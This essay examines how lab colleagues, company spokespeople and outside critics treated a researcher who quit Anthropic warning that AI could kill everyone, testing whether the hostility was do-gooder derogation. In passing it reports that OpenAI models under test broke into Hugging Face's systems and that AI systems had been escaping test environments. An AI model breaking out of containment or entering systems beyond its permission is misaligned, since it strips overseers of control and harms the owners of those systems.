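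He wrote that many OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas he thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes and raced anyway. An OpenAI engineer might find the first charge patronising, but the charge against Anthropic's staff is arguably worse, since most people blame someone who knowingly takes a terrible risk more than someone who hasn't noticed it.

Coxon also objected to who was making the decision, writing that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He was fairly hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down. That summer, OpenAI models being tested had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he thought the scare had made an agreement more likely. But he doubted the world was on track to avoid a global race, and thought preventing one might require "a temporary ban on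 improving model capabilities". He ended by asking researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind.

The researcher thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure the labs were under (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), but he didn't accuse anyone of faking it. The next day he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners eventually. Colleagues who saw only his thread wouldn't have known about this statement, which is much milder than "neither company is acting responsibly".

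### How colleagues answered

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he also stressed that current models pose little risk, but he was worried about what they might help to build.

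Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align their systems. Lichtenberg reported that a third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

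Fewer people at OpenAI seem to have replied. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, mentions two members of OpenAI's safety staff who said in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. It also lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for extreme caution. But Pachocki had given a similar warning shortly before Coxon resigned, so it's hard to count his call as a reaction to the resignation.

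On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing AI development. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, he warned that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months. paddo reports that he told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

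These people agreed with different parts of what Coxon had said, and some parts got no support from them at all.

| What Coxon said | What people who stayed said |
|---|---|
| The people building AI think it could kill everyone | Hubinger and Marks confirmed it |
| Nobody rigorously understands the mind of a superintelligence | Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning one |
| Anthropic races because it distrusts its rivals | Marks agreed that AI companies do, and added commercial pressure |
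| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best |
| A temporary ban on improving models may be necessary | Amodei wanted a slower pace, without halting training |

The fourth row matters most for do-gooder derogation because it contains the reproach. Hubinger's answer was generous, but it still defended his employer. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and that Coxon described the danger correctly, and still think the people at Anthropic are behaving as well as anyone could in their position. The paddo post makes a similar complaint about Amodei, that he accepted Coxon's diagnosis and then kept building.

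### What the companies said

Neither company answered reporters at first. In a later statement, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The spokesperson added that the industry should find a lawful and verifiable way to pace its release of powerful models.

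This doesn't really answer Coxon's objection, which was to building the models at all. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so a slower release schedule wouldn't have prevented it. But the quoted remarks don't attack Coxon, though a company that wanted to discredit him could have pointed out how briefly he had worked there. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo.

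### Leike, Sharma and Robinson

The same post claims that earlier resignations met with silence from inside the labs, which isn't quite true of Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied on X that he was very sad to see Leike leave and agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then posted a longer message thanking Leike and defending the company's record. Their courtesy is weak evidence of how anyone else felt, since executives have obvious reasons to be gracious to a well-known scientist while journalists are watching.

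Mrinank Sharma gave his colleagues at Anthropic less to resent. He wrote in his February 2026 resignation letter, quoted by Fortune, that he had seen how hard it is to live by one's values "within myself, within the organization", and in society at large. He included himself among the people at fault, and according to Il Sole 24 Ore, he left to devote himself to writing and poetry. A colleague could easily have read the letter as one man's change of heart. Anthropic had no immediate comment, and paddo's description of silence seems to fit this case.

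When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and wrote that its "culture is broken", the company replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI defended itself without attacking Robinson's character, as Anthropic did in its statement about Coxon.

### Whether the support counts against the theory

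Do-gooder derogation should be strongest among people who do the leaver's job. A safety researcher who hears that AI may kill everyone can conclude that their work is even more important, but a pretraining researcher can't, because their job is to make the models more capable. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all do safety research, so their support doesn't test the theory's clearest prediction. A supportive post from someone on Coxon's team would be much better evidence against the theory.

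Still, safety staff had some reason to feel accused. Coxon criticised the attempt to "speedrun alignment", and Hubinger's team works on alignment. Monin also found that people who said being moral was important to their identity reacted more strongly to rebels, which suggests that Anthropic's safety researchers should react unusually strongly. Their public support for Coxon is weak evidence against that.

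Three favourable replies wouldn't settle much even if the colleagues had been picked at random, and these colleagues chose to reply. Suppose 70% of colleagues would think well of Coxon if nobody felt judged by him. If resentment lowered everyone's opinion by a d of 0.3, about the size the replication evidence suggests, roughly 59% would still think well of him. Three randomly chosen colleagues would then all be favourable about 20% of the time, compared with 34% without resentment. Three favourable replies would therefore favour the theory's critics by less than two to one.

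*Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports hundreds of responses to Coxon from across the industry, some of which voiced doubts. Reporters quoted only a few people who had stayed at the labs, and naturally chose those with the most surprising things to say. An alignment lead who says that his own company has no plan is more newsworthy than an engineer who complains that Coxon is full of himself, especially if the engineer complains in private.

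Anyone at Anthropic who resented Coxon also had good reason to keep quiet after Hubinger called him correct, and more reason after Amodei agreed. People at Anthropic may have been polite because they were following their managers' lead, as colleagues in the South Korean study of whistleblowers seemed to do when their managers were hostile.

Silence among OpenAI's staff became even harder to interpret that autumn, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed the grounds and wrote that the way OpenAI handled the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports their warning of a chilling effect. The firings came after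 Coxon's resignation, so they can't explain how staff responded to him, but they may have affected how openly people discussed Robinson's resignation. An employee who is afraid to criticise the company will hesitate to praise someone who has just done so, whatever they think of the person.

OpenAI fired the three, so they didn't leave on principle, but their letter is one of the few first-hand accounts of how people inside a lab behave after a dispute over safety. They described their colleagues as frightened rather than cold, and said they were immensely proud to have been part of the team. Robinson was also kind about the people he left behind. Neither account rules out lost friendships, because people who have just fallen out with friends over something like this may not want to say so publicly, especially if they hope to make up.

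Coxon's remark about executives is another reason for caution. If people at the labs hide their fear of AI from the press, they could just as easily hide their irritation with a former colleague. But Hubinger's reply was risky to post. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Nolan reports could approach $2 trillion, when Hubinger, one of its senior scientists, said publicly that it had no plan for the most dangerous part of its work. People who are only trying to look good don't usually do that, so he was probably sincere about the danger.

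This doesn't show whether he likes Coxon, because a person can think a critic is right about the facts and still find the critic unbearable.

Agreeing might itself be a way of coping with the reproach. Someone who says "Jacob is correct" joins the critics instead of being their target, without having to resign. This is plausible, and it fits the essay experiments in which students who had argued against gay rights admired the person who refused. But it is a risky argument for defenders of the theory, because if insults and compliments are both taken as signs that people feel threatened, no reaction could count against the theory. It would be fairer to treat the replies to Coxon as evidence against strong resentment among Anthropic's safety staff. There is almost no evidence either way about anybody else.

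Anthropic may also be an unusually friendly place for someone who leaves on principle. Its founders quit OpenAI to start it in 2021, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Amodei has given a moral reason for his own departure, telling The Decoder that people who work for an insincere leader are just contributing to something bad. In the same interview he called for "more people willing to go against their own interests". It would be awkward for his employees to treat resignation as a betrayal. He did, however, dismiss as nonsense the arguments of people who think it provable that AI can't be made safe. Colleagues at a lab with a different history might react differently.

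### The July letter

Many people who stayed at the labs had already signed the July 2026 letter asking the US government to support a slower pace. Nolan reports more than 1,300 signatures, while Lichtenberg, writing for the same magazine a day later, and The Philadelphia Inquirer both report more than 1,100. The most likely explanation is that people kept signing after the launch and some reporters used the earlier count. "More than 1,100" is the safer figure because it is true in either case. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatures from OpenAI, which would be around a third of the total.

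The letter makes the support for Coxon less surprising. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist had already signed it, so an employee who said publicly in September that AI was moving dangerously fast was repeating a view that company leaders had endorsed. Economists call this a preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion they had kept to themselves once enough others have done so. Leike had no such letter to support him in 2024, which may partly explain why his colleagues were quieter.

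The letter is weaker evidence that stayers approve of leaving. Its signatories asked the government to act, and none had to give up a job, a salary or a project. Il Sole 24 Ore names both Coxon and Amodei as signatories of what appears to be the same letter. Coxon resigned within weeks from the company Amodei runs, so signing didn't commit anyone to a view about whether to stay.

Signing the same petition could even make colleagues more irritated by the leaver, since hardly anyone resembles a worried Anthropic researcher more closely than a fellow signatory, and Coxon then made a much bigger sacrifice by leaving. An anonymous survey comparing what signatories and non-signatories think of Coxon would be a good way to find out whether shared concern makes people warmer toward a leaver or more irritated.

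### The argument for staying

Most of the stayers who have explained themselves give roughly the same reason, that somebody is going to build superintelligence and if the careful people stop, the careless ones will do it without them. They argue that a careful lab at the front can study the most powerful models, show that safeguards are practical, and be taken seriously by governments. Stanciuc describes the situation as a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real but thinks they can't stop alone.

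Amodei made a related point when he told Good Morning America that a pause would work only if "all of the relevant AI players, including geopolitical adversaries" agreed to it and could verify that the others were complying. He also said the world should at least try. On this view, a company that stops alone loses its influence and changes nothing else.

The argument has some merit, but it depends on how much an extra competitor speeds everyone up. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. If a careful lab joins a race between careless ones and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if its presence makes every lab hurry, and that adds six percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the overall risk rises to 21% and the careful lab should have stayed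 out. Nobody knows the real numbers. Anthropic's own history is a little discouraging, since people who were worried about OpenAI left it and founded what became its chief rival.

The argument also depends on the careful lab staying careful. Amodei has admitted to "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and Coxon's main worry was what such pressure does to a company over time. The argument also depends on the competitors really being worse. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at the labs about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If researchers at several labs each sincerely believe that theirs is the responsible one, at least some of them are wrong.

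Even if Anthropic is right to exist, it doesn't follow that a particular person should work there. Hubinger's case for working there is fairly strong. He works on the problem he is afraid of, and whoever replaced him might be worse at it. He can also speak with an authority that outsiders lack, and paddo argues that his endorsement turned one man's claim into a disclosure. If everyone who agreed with Coxon had already resigned, nobody inside would have been left to confirm what Coxon said.

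A pretraining researcher has a weaker case for staying. Their work makes the models more powerful, so to justify it they have to believe that Anthropic's lead is itself good for safety. They might reply that the company would hire someone else if they left. That is probably true, but it also means their staying doesn't do much good. If the theory is right, these researchers resent Coxon most, and they also have the hardest time answering him.

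### The argument as a shield

A good argument can also be a defence against guilt, and it is difficult to tell from outside whether someone accepts it on its merits or because it makes them feel less guilty. Many staff at Anthropic held shares in the company, which was about to go public, so they had a financial reason to find the case for staying convincing. That doesn't make the argument wrong, since people are sometimes paid a great deal to do the right thing.

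One way to tell whether stayers base their decision on their argument for staying would be to ask what would make them leave. Someone who is really weighing the risks should be able to name something, such as their employer ignoring a failed safety test or racing ahead after its rivals had agreed to slow down. Anthropic has a company policy of this sort, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen its safeguards. A researcher who can't think of anything is probably using the argument mainly to justify a decision made for other reasons.

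Stayers could also use the argument that responsible people stay and do the work to accuse leavers of abandoning their colleagues at the worst possible moment. A stayer could then look down on Coxon with a clear conscience. An outsider could hardly tell this from do-gooder derogation, although it might be an honest moral judgement that the stayer would have made anyway. Hubinger, at least, hasn't used the argument this way. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best, but he still said publicly that the man who had just quit it was correct.

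## How have industry peers and commentators treated the leavers, and is it derogation?

Many commentators attacked Jacob Coxon personally after he resigned from Anthropic, but most of those attacks probably weren't do-gooder derogation. The theory predicts dislike mainly from people who did what the rebel refused to do, and hardly any of Coxon's best-known critics had trained a frontier model. They had other reasons to object to him, and a few of their claims about him were true.

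### What the critics attacked

Someone who rejects a warning can dispute its claim or make an ad hominem attack on the competence, motives, ties or state of mind of the person who made it. Coxon's critics often did both in the same article.

The simplest criticism was that Coxon's claim lacked evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, called the thread vague and pointed out that Coxon hadn't shared any emails or screenshots, or identified a project that regulators could shut down. That's a reasonable complaint about a thread that accuses two companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Forlini also said that Coxon suggested no new legislation, which is a little unfair because the thread briefly mentioned a temporary ban on improving models.

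Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the two labs, rejected the claim but defended Coxon. In his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing. He argued that current models are superhuman at some mathematics and programming but weak at intuition and creativity, and that people still have to build the models and decide who gets the computing power. He therefore expected AI that helps to improve itself to speed up research without its makers losing control of it. He also wrote that Coxon was acting "genuinely and with good intentions", and that scapegoating him over personal details wasn't useful.

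Some politicians and officials also disagreed with Coxon without attacking him. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's words "scary as hell" but thought a pause was impossible because China wouldn't join it. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. This was ruder than Cruz's response, but it still criticized the warning rather than Coxon.

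The political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned Coxon's competence instead. In a reply to the thread, he said he was surprised Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, called Coxon an entry-level employee without an impressive technical background.

In *The contagion of fear* (2026), a post on the blog The Observation Deck, the computer builder Bryan Cantrill challenges Coxon's competence but also makes a substantive argument. He writes that Coxon is "not an expert on critical infrastructure, nor on bioweapons", nor on extinction. He then argues from his experience building computers that engineering takes more than intelligence. Somebody has to handle physical things, and robots can't yet do most of that work and don't seem likely to learn it as soon as the extinction forecasts require.

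Critics of Coxon's motives mostly accused him of helping the industry he had just left. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) described apocalyptic announcements as a reliable way for AI companies to build hype and influence regulation. The Daily Wire went further, calling the resignation "an op" and suggesting that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and wanted regulatory capture, in which a company influences its regulators and uses the rules against competitors.

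Elon Musk's remark about a "psy-op" is often repeated without its context. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes his original post, which said that "the groundwork for this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been in preparation for a long time and added, "This was just the match that lit the fire." Musk was alleging a wider campaign of manipulation, and he didn't say whether Coxon was part of it.

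Musk was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who had looked into Coxon's ties and saw the thread as the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. According to The Daily Wire, the writer Brian Chau also linked Coxon to Newspeak, a British organisation that Chau said specialised in influence campaigns. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on human-level AI for decades, titled his essay *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.

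In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026), a software engineer, argued that readers should know about the internet subculture behind many of the loudest AI warnings, including its winter ceremonies about the end of humanity, before trusting its alumni. He described the group as a social scene whose members fund, employ and date one another, and denied that it was a secret society.

A few critics suggested that Coxon wasn't thinking clearly. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, wrote that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* gave him a silly nickname but was otherwise fairly kind to him.

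Seniority might not have protected him. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior and better-credentialed people had said much the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton is about as credentialed as anyone in the field, yet a commenter on Gary Marcus's post about Hinton's *60 Minutes* interview asked, "Is he going senile?" The commenter had just called Hinton "no slouch", so he or she sounds more baffled than resentful. Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic is a less useful comparison because it drew far less comment than Coxon's.

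Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he had left before any of his equity vested. He told Fox News that he hadn't coordinated his resignation with a third party, and told Time that calling him a doomer was "kind of insane" given what AI companies' own chief executives say.

### Which charges were true

Bremmer's figure of six weeks was almost certainly wrong. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares vest after six months, which fits his statement that he left two months too early. The Daily Wire estimated five months at most, and Gizmodo cited a Business Insider report of "a matter of months". Tenbarge gave "about six weeks (or at most a few months)", citing a post by the technology writer Ed Zitron. Four months is the best figure, although it comes from Coxon. Axios had published it about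 three hours before Bremmer posted.

Both numbers leave out most of Coxon's career. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects there, including GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo. Whatever his job title was, he had spent three years training models at two leading labs, which is more than entry-level experience.

His short stay does weaken one part of the accusation, where he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He had seen much less of Anthropic than of OpenAI, and he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. Bremmer could fairly have asked how four months justified that claim.

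The charge that Coxon coordinated with the press is true, but the coordination was fairly ordinary. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story based on an interview just before 8 p.m. in New York, and Coxon posted his thread within minutes. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups about his plan beforehand and asked them to share the thread. He calls this normal practice and doesn't think anyone involved expected the thread to spread as far as it did.

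Thayer's evidence for something more sinister was that staff at three AI policy groups had shared the thread within 15 minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and a major investor in Anthropic. According to The Daily Wire, the grants included more than $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project since 2024 and $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025.

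The shared funder is less suspicious than it sounds, because AI safety is a small field with a few large donors, and almost any three groups in it might have one in common. People who work on AI policy are also likely to notice a dramatic resignation from Anthropic quickly, even without advance warning. The early reposts are reasonable evidence that some of these groups knew in advance, but not that Anthropic or Tallinn planned the resignation. Showing that would take something like a message or a payment, and nobody seems to have found one.

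Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, answered the conspiracy theories by arguing that no fake grassroots campaign can get more than 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the industry would have a better image. This is a good argument against the claim that the whole reaction was manufactured, but it doesn't rule out a planned launch that became genuinely popular, which is roughly what Lambert thinks happened.

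The weakest argument for orchestration is that the panic was too sudden to be natural. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026) excerpts an Issues & Insights editorial which claims that whenever a story suddenly takes off, someone is behind it, a standard that would make every popular story a plot. The editorial also lists earlier warnings from Stephen Hawking and the heads of AI labs that caused no comparable panic. Coxon told Wired that the timing made the difference, because AI systems had recently been escaping their test environments.

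The story about a public relations firm is plausible but unconfirmed. On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a firm called DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. DEY. also represents many prominent AI safety advocates. The report's sources were anonymous, and one said that the firm had booked another advocate, Nate Soares, in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the Pirate Wires post to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*.

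Pirate Wires saw this as contradicting Coxon's denial, and it might. According to The Daily Wire, Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had coordinated his resignation with any third party. His answer was misleading if DEY. helped him plan the announcement, but true if the firm started handling his calls only after many television producers had phoned. The claim about Soares is the most damaging because it suggests that the firm knew beforehand, but it comes from one unnamed person.

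Coxon clearly had worries before he joined Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by The Daily Wire, reported that he moved there from OpenAI because Anthropic was known for its safety work. The Daily Wire concluded that he "clearly arrived at Anthropic with the idea of quitting in mind". A much simpler explanation is that he hoped Anthropic would be better and decided that it wasn't.

Chau found Coxon's photo on Newspeak's website. The photo shows some connection, but not what Coxon did there or whether anyone there had anything to do with his resignation, which came several years into a technical career. The Daily Wire called him "a political operative" based on the photo, then corrected this to say that he had at least been one in the past.

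If Coxon already thought AI was extremely dangerous, Bremmer's objection mostly fails, because Coxon wouldn't have reached his conclusion in six weeks or four months. But his resignation would then reflect what he had believed for years more than what he saw inside Anthropic. That is a fair objection, and Coxon partly concedes it. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe.

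Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, so The Daily Wire was right that losing his Anthropic shares doesn't settle whether he was motivated by money. But that equity would be a strange motive, because he accused OpenAI of recklessness and floated a ban that would have stopped it from improving its products. And if he was secretly helping Anthropic overtake OpenAI, as The Daily Wire also suggested, he was working against the only shares he had. His career would be a more plausible selfish motive. He told Wired he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditing agency, and Gizmodo observed that he surely had more options than the week before.

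### Who had worked on frontier AI

The table shows what some of the critics do and what they mainly went after.

| Critic | Background | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | owns a frontier AI company | motive and coordination |
| Nathan Lambert, Interconnects | AI researcher outside OpenAI and Anthropic | the claim |
| Ben Goertzel | veteran AI researcher outside the two labs | ties and media tactics |
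| Bryan Cantrill, The Observation Deck | builds computers | the claim and competence |
| Duncan | software engineer | ties |
| Hamiel | writes about the risks of new technology | the claim and state of mind |
| Ian Bremmer | political scientist | competence |
| Forlini | AI reporter | the claim |
| Tenbarge | journalist | motive |
| The Daily Wire | conservative news site | everything except state of mind |

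Musk is the only person in the table who runs the kind of company Coxon condemned, and nobody in it is known to have done Coxon's job. At first glance, this is roughly the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because so few people train frontier models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 people do this work and 4% of them insult Coxon online, while another 500,000 people post about AI and 1% of them insult him. The insiders are four times as likely to insult him, as the theory predicts, but they write only 200 of the 5,200 insults, so a collection of the most prominent attacks would include hardly any from insiders. Journalists and bloggers, unlike engineers, also publish their opinions for a living.

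So the list can't show whether involvement makes people more hostile. But a lot of the personal hostility in it came from people who had no pretraining work to feel guilty about, and that hostility needs another explanation.

Politics explains some of the criticism. The Daily Wire worried that Democrats would gain control of AI, and it counted only three Republicans among the 22 officials who responded to Coxon by calling for regulation. Tenbarge and Hamiel, by contrast, suspected that the companies were enjoying themselves. Tenbarge also wanted attention for the harms AI is already doing, such as pollution and fake nude images. People who have spent years on those problems could reasonably be annoyed when a researcher gets 150 million views for warning about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

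Money can explain personal attacks too, since someone paid to write insults doesn't need to feel judged by the target. Obsolete describes how the watchdog Tyler Johnston caught Build American AI, an industry-backed advocacy group, paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. The group's sister organisation, the political fund Leading the Future, said that a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement. There is no evidence that either group targeted Coxon.

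Musk fits the theory better than anyone else in the table, but he is a poor test of it. He may have felt accused as the owner of an AI lab, but he also had commercial and political reasons to dislike a campaign for regulation. About two days after the "psy op" post, according to Osterhout, he publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's essay in favour of slowing AI development. He had attacked the way a warning spread and then accepted much of the warning. This is somewhat like Minson and Monin's finding that meat-eaters seemed less keen to defend meat after thinking badly of vegetarians, but it could just as easily mean that Musk distrusts activists and was already worried about AI.

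In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist with no formal ties to Silicon Valley, was furious with the companies, and particularly with the Anthropic staff who said that Coxon was right and kept working there. He called their rhetoric "deranged". He had as much reason as Hamiel to find Coxon ridiculous, because he doesn't believe that systems built on today's language models can become superintelligent.

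Newport doesn't hold Coxon's resignation against him, which is how an uninvolved observer might behave under the theory, but he doesn't admire Coxon much either. Newport mentions another former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that AI was only months away from runaway self-improvement.

### Telling derogation from fair criticism

The easiest check is whether the critic addresses the claim. Cantrill clearly does, since most of his rebuttal would still make sense without Coxon's name. Hamiel uses insults, but he also asks how exactly an AI would kill everyone and cites a report by the research organisation RAND. The report couldn't show that AI could definitely create an extinction threat, but it couldn't rule that out either. Bremmer's one-line reply doesn't address the claim.

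Critics can also respond to claims that a leaver didn't make. Cantrill, for example, wrongly credited Coxon with Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon worries about what the labs will build next and doesn't think today's AI threatens civilisation. Hamiel's point that superintelligence doesn't exist yet therefore only partly answers him. Lambert and Cantrill make the stronger objection that it won't arrive in the way or at the speed Coxon fears.

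Personal questions can still be relevant. Part of Coxon's thread was testimony about what people at the labs say in private, and readers had to take his word for it, so it was worth asking whether he had heard these conversations himself and whether he stood to profit. Those questions became less important once Hubinger had backed him. Osterhout's account puts Hubinger's reply after Bremmer's, but the timestamps show that Hubinger posted about a day earlier.

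A more revealing test is whether the critic would hold the same fact against an ally. If a researcher left Anthropic after four months and announced that its safety work was superb, some people who thought four months was far too short for Coxon would probably share the post without checking how long the researcher had worked there. The test also applies to Coxon's supporters. Anyone who doesn't mind his reported use of a PR firm shouldn't mind if a researcher who defends the labs uses one.

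Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", as Forlini reports, and complained that he offered no proof of negligence. But according to Obsolete, she had earlier exposed Build American AI, which was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Lorenz criticized people who spread fear about AI whether they wanted more regulation or less, so there's little reason to think she was singling Coxon out.

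Cantrill does less well, because if Coxon can't judge extinction risk without being an expert on bioweapons, then Cantrill, who builds computers, can't rule it out either. He partly admits this by calling his own domain narrow and confining most of his argument to it. He also puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the extraordinary claim, which is a respectable reason to demand more expertise from Coxon than from himself.

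Failing the test shows that a critic is biased, but not why. The Daily Wire treated the shared funder behind three advocacy groups as proof of a scheme, and would perhaps have objected less to a donor who funded three groups opposed to regulation. Partisanship would be enough to explain that double standard, since people apply double standards even to opponents who don't make them feel guilty.

The criterion closest to do-gooder derogation is whether hostility rises with the critic's own involvement. Researchers can't apply it to a single critic, who has only one level of involvement, so they would have to compare groups. For instance, they could survey opinions of Coxon among pretraining engineers at other labs, AI researchers at universities and programmers who have never trained a model. If the pretraining engineers liked him least, even after allowing for how dangerous each person thinks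 AI is and how much money they have in it, that would be good evidence for derogation.

That allowance matters because people who build frontier models may be less frightened of them for ordinary reasons. Most people wouldn't choose a job they thought would probably kill their families. An engineer who disagrees with Coxon about the danger could easily find him irresponsible for scaring the public, even if Coxon had never worked at a lab.

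### What a single insult tells us

Even an openly personal attack is weak evidence that the attacker feels threatened, because many people who don't feel threatened also make personal attacks. To use invented numbers, suppose that before reading what a critic wrote, we think there's a 30% chance that the critic feels morally threatened by Coxon. Suppose too that 60% of threatened critics attack him personally, and so do 40% of the rest. Reading a personal attack would then raise our estimate from 30% to only about 39%.

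Out of 100 critics, 30 feel threatened and 18 of those make a personal attack. The other 70 don't feel threatened, but 28 of them make a personal attack anyway. That gives 46 personal attacks, 18 of them from threatened people. In the notation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(threatened | attack) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

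So reading the insult should raise our estimate of the chance that the critic feels threatened from 30% to about 39%, which means the critic probably still doesn't feel threatened. Of the 54 critics who make no personal attack, 12 feel threatened too, or about 22%.

The result depends on how much more often threatened people make personal attacks than others do. Here they do it 1.5 times as often. They would have to do it about 2.3 times as often to raise the probability that a critic feels threatened from 30% to 50%. That might be true in a seminar, where people are usually polite unless something is bothering them, but it's hard to believe about X, where strangers insult each other over trivial things.

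Who the critic is can matter more than what the critic says. If the critic does pretraining at a rival lab, we might start with a 50% probability of derogation instead of 30%, and the same insult would raise that to 60%. If the critic is a political scientist who has never trained a model, we might start at 10% and end up at about 14%. Further insults from the same person add little evidence, because someone who is rude in one post tends to be rude in the next, whatever the cause.

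### Why calling a critic threatened is no answer

Even if someone proved that Cantrill wrote his post because Coxon had made him feel like a coward, his argument about the physical world, including how well robots can build a data centre, would be just as strong. A person's motive for making an argument can't make it wrong, though it can affect how carefully we check it, especially if the argument relies on facts that only they know.

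Telling critics that they feel threatened is also an ad hominem attack, and it is unusually hard to answer because denying it sounds defensive and getting angry seems to confirm it. Coxon's supporters could use it against anyone who disagreed with him, including Lambert, who was generous to him, and Lorenz, who only wanted to see evidence.

Coxon's opponents make the same mistake when they respond to his warning by pointing to his publicist. Who booked Coxon's interviews has no bearing on whether Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Likewise, Forlini's feelings about the man who wrote the thread don't affect whether it has enough evidence behind it. The best answer to Forlini would be to produce one of the emails Forlini asked for.

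## Does the resentment spread to the wider public?

There is no sign that the public has turned against Jacob Coxon or anyone else who quit an AI lab on principle, but pollsters don't seem to have asked about them. In the weeks after his resignation, large majorities of Americans said they were worried about AI and wanted companies to slow down or put safety first. The attacks on Coxon evidently didn't convince most people that AI is harmless, but these answers don't show what people think of him.

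Hostility towards leavers could spread to the public in three ways. People may hear that a leaver is a fraud or a plant, and believe that person's warning less. They may adopt the view of a party or politician they already support. Or they may feel accused themselves, because they use AI, work with it or own shares in the companies that build it.

Only people who feel accused would be engaging in do-gooder derogation. Someone who distrusts Coxon after reading about his publicist has adopted the critics' opinion without their motive, whatever that was, and might drop it if the story turned out to be wrong.

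### Attacks on a scientist's motives and competence

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on how much personal attacks damage a scientist's claims, one with 439 students and the other with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83.

Each participant rated 12 invented or obscure scientific claims from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), along with 12 others that disguised the purpose of the study. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Six claims appeared alone, and each of the other six came with a different criticism of the research or the researcher. The table shows how many points each criticism moved the average rating towards opposition.

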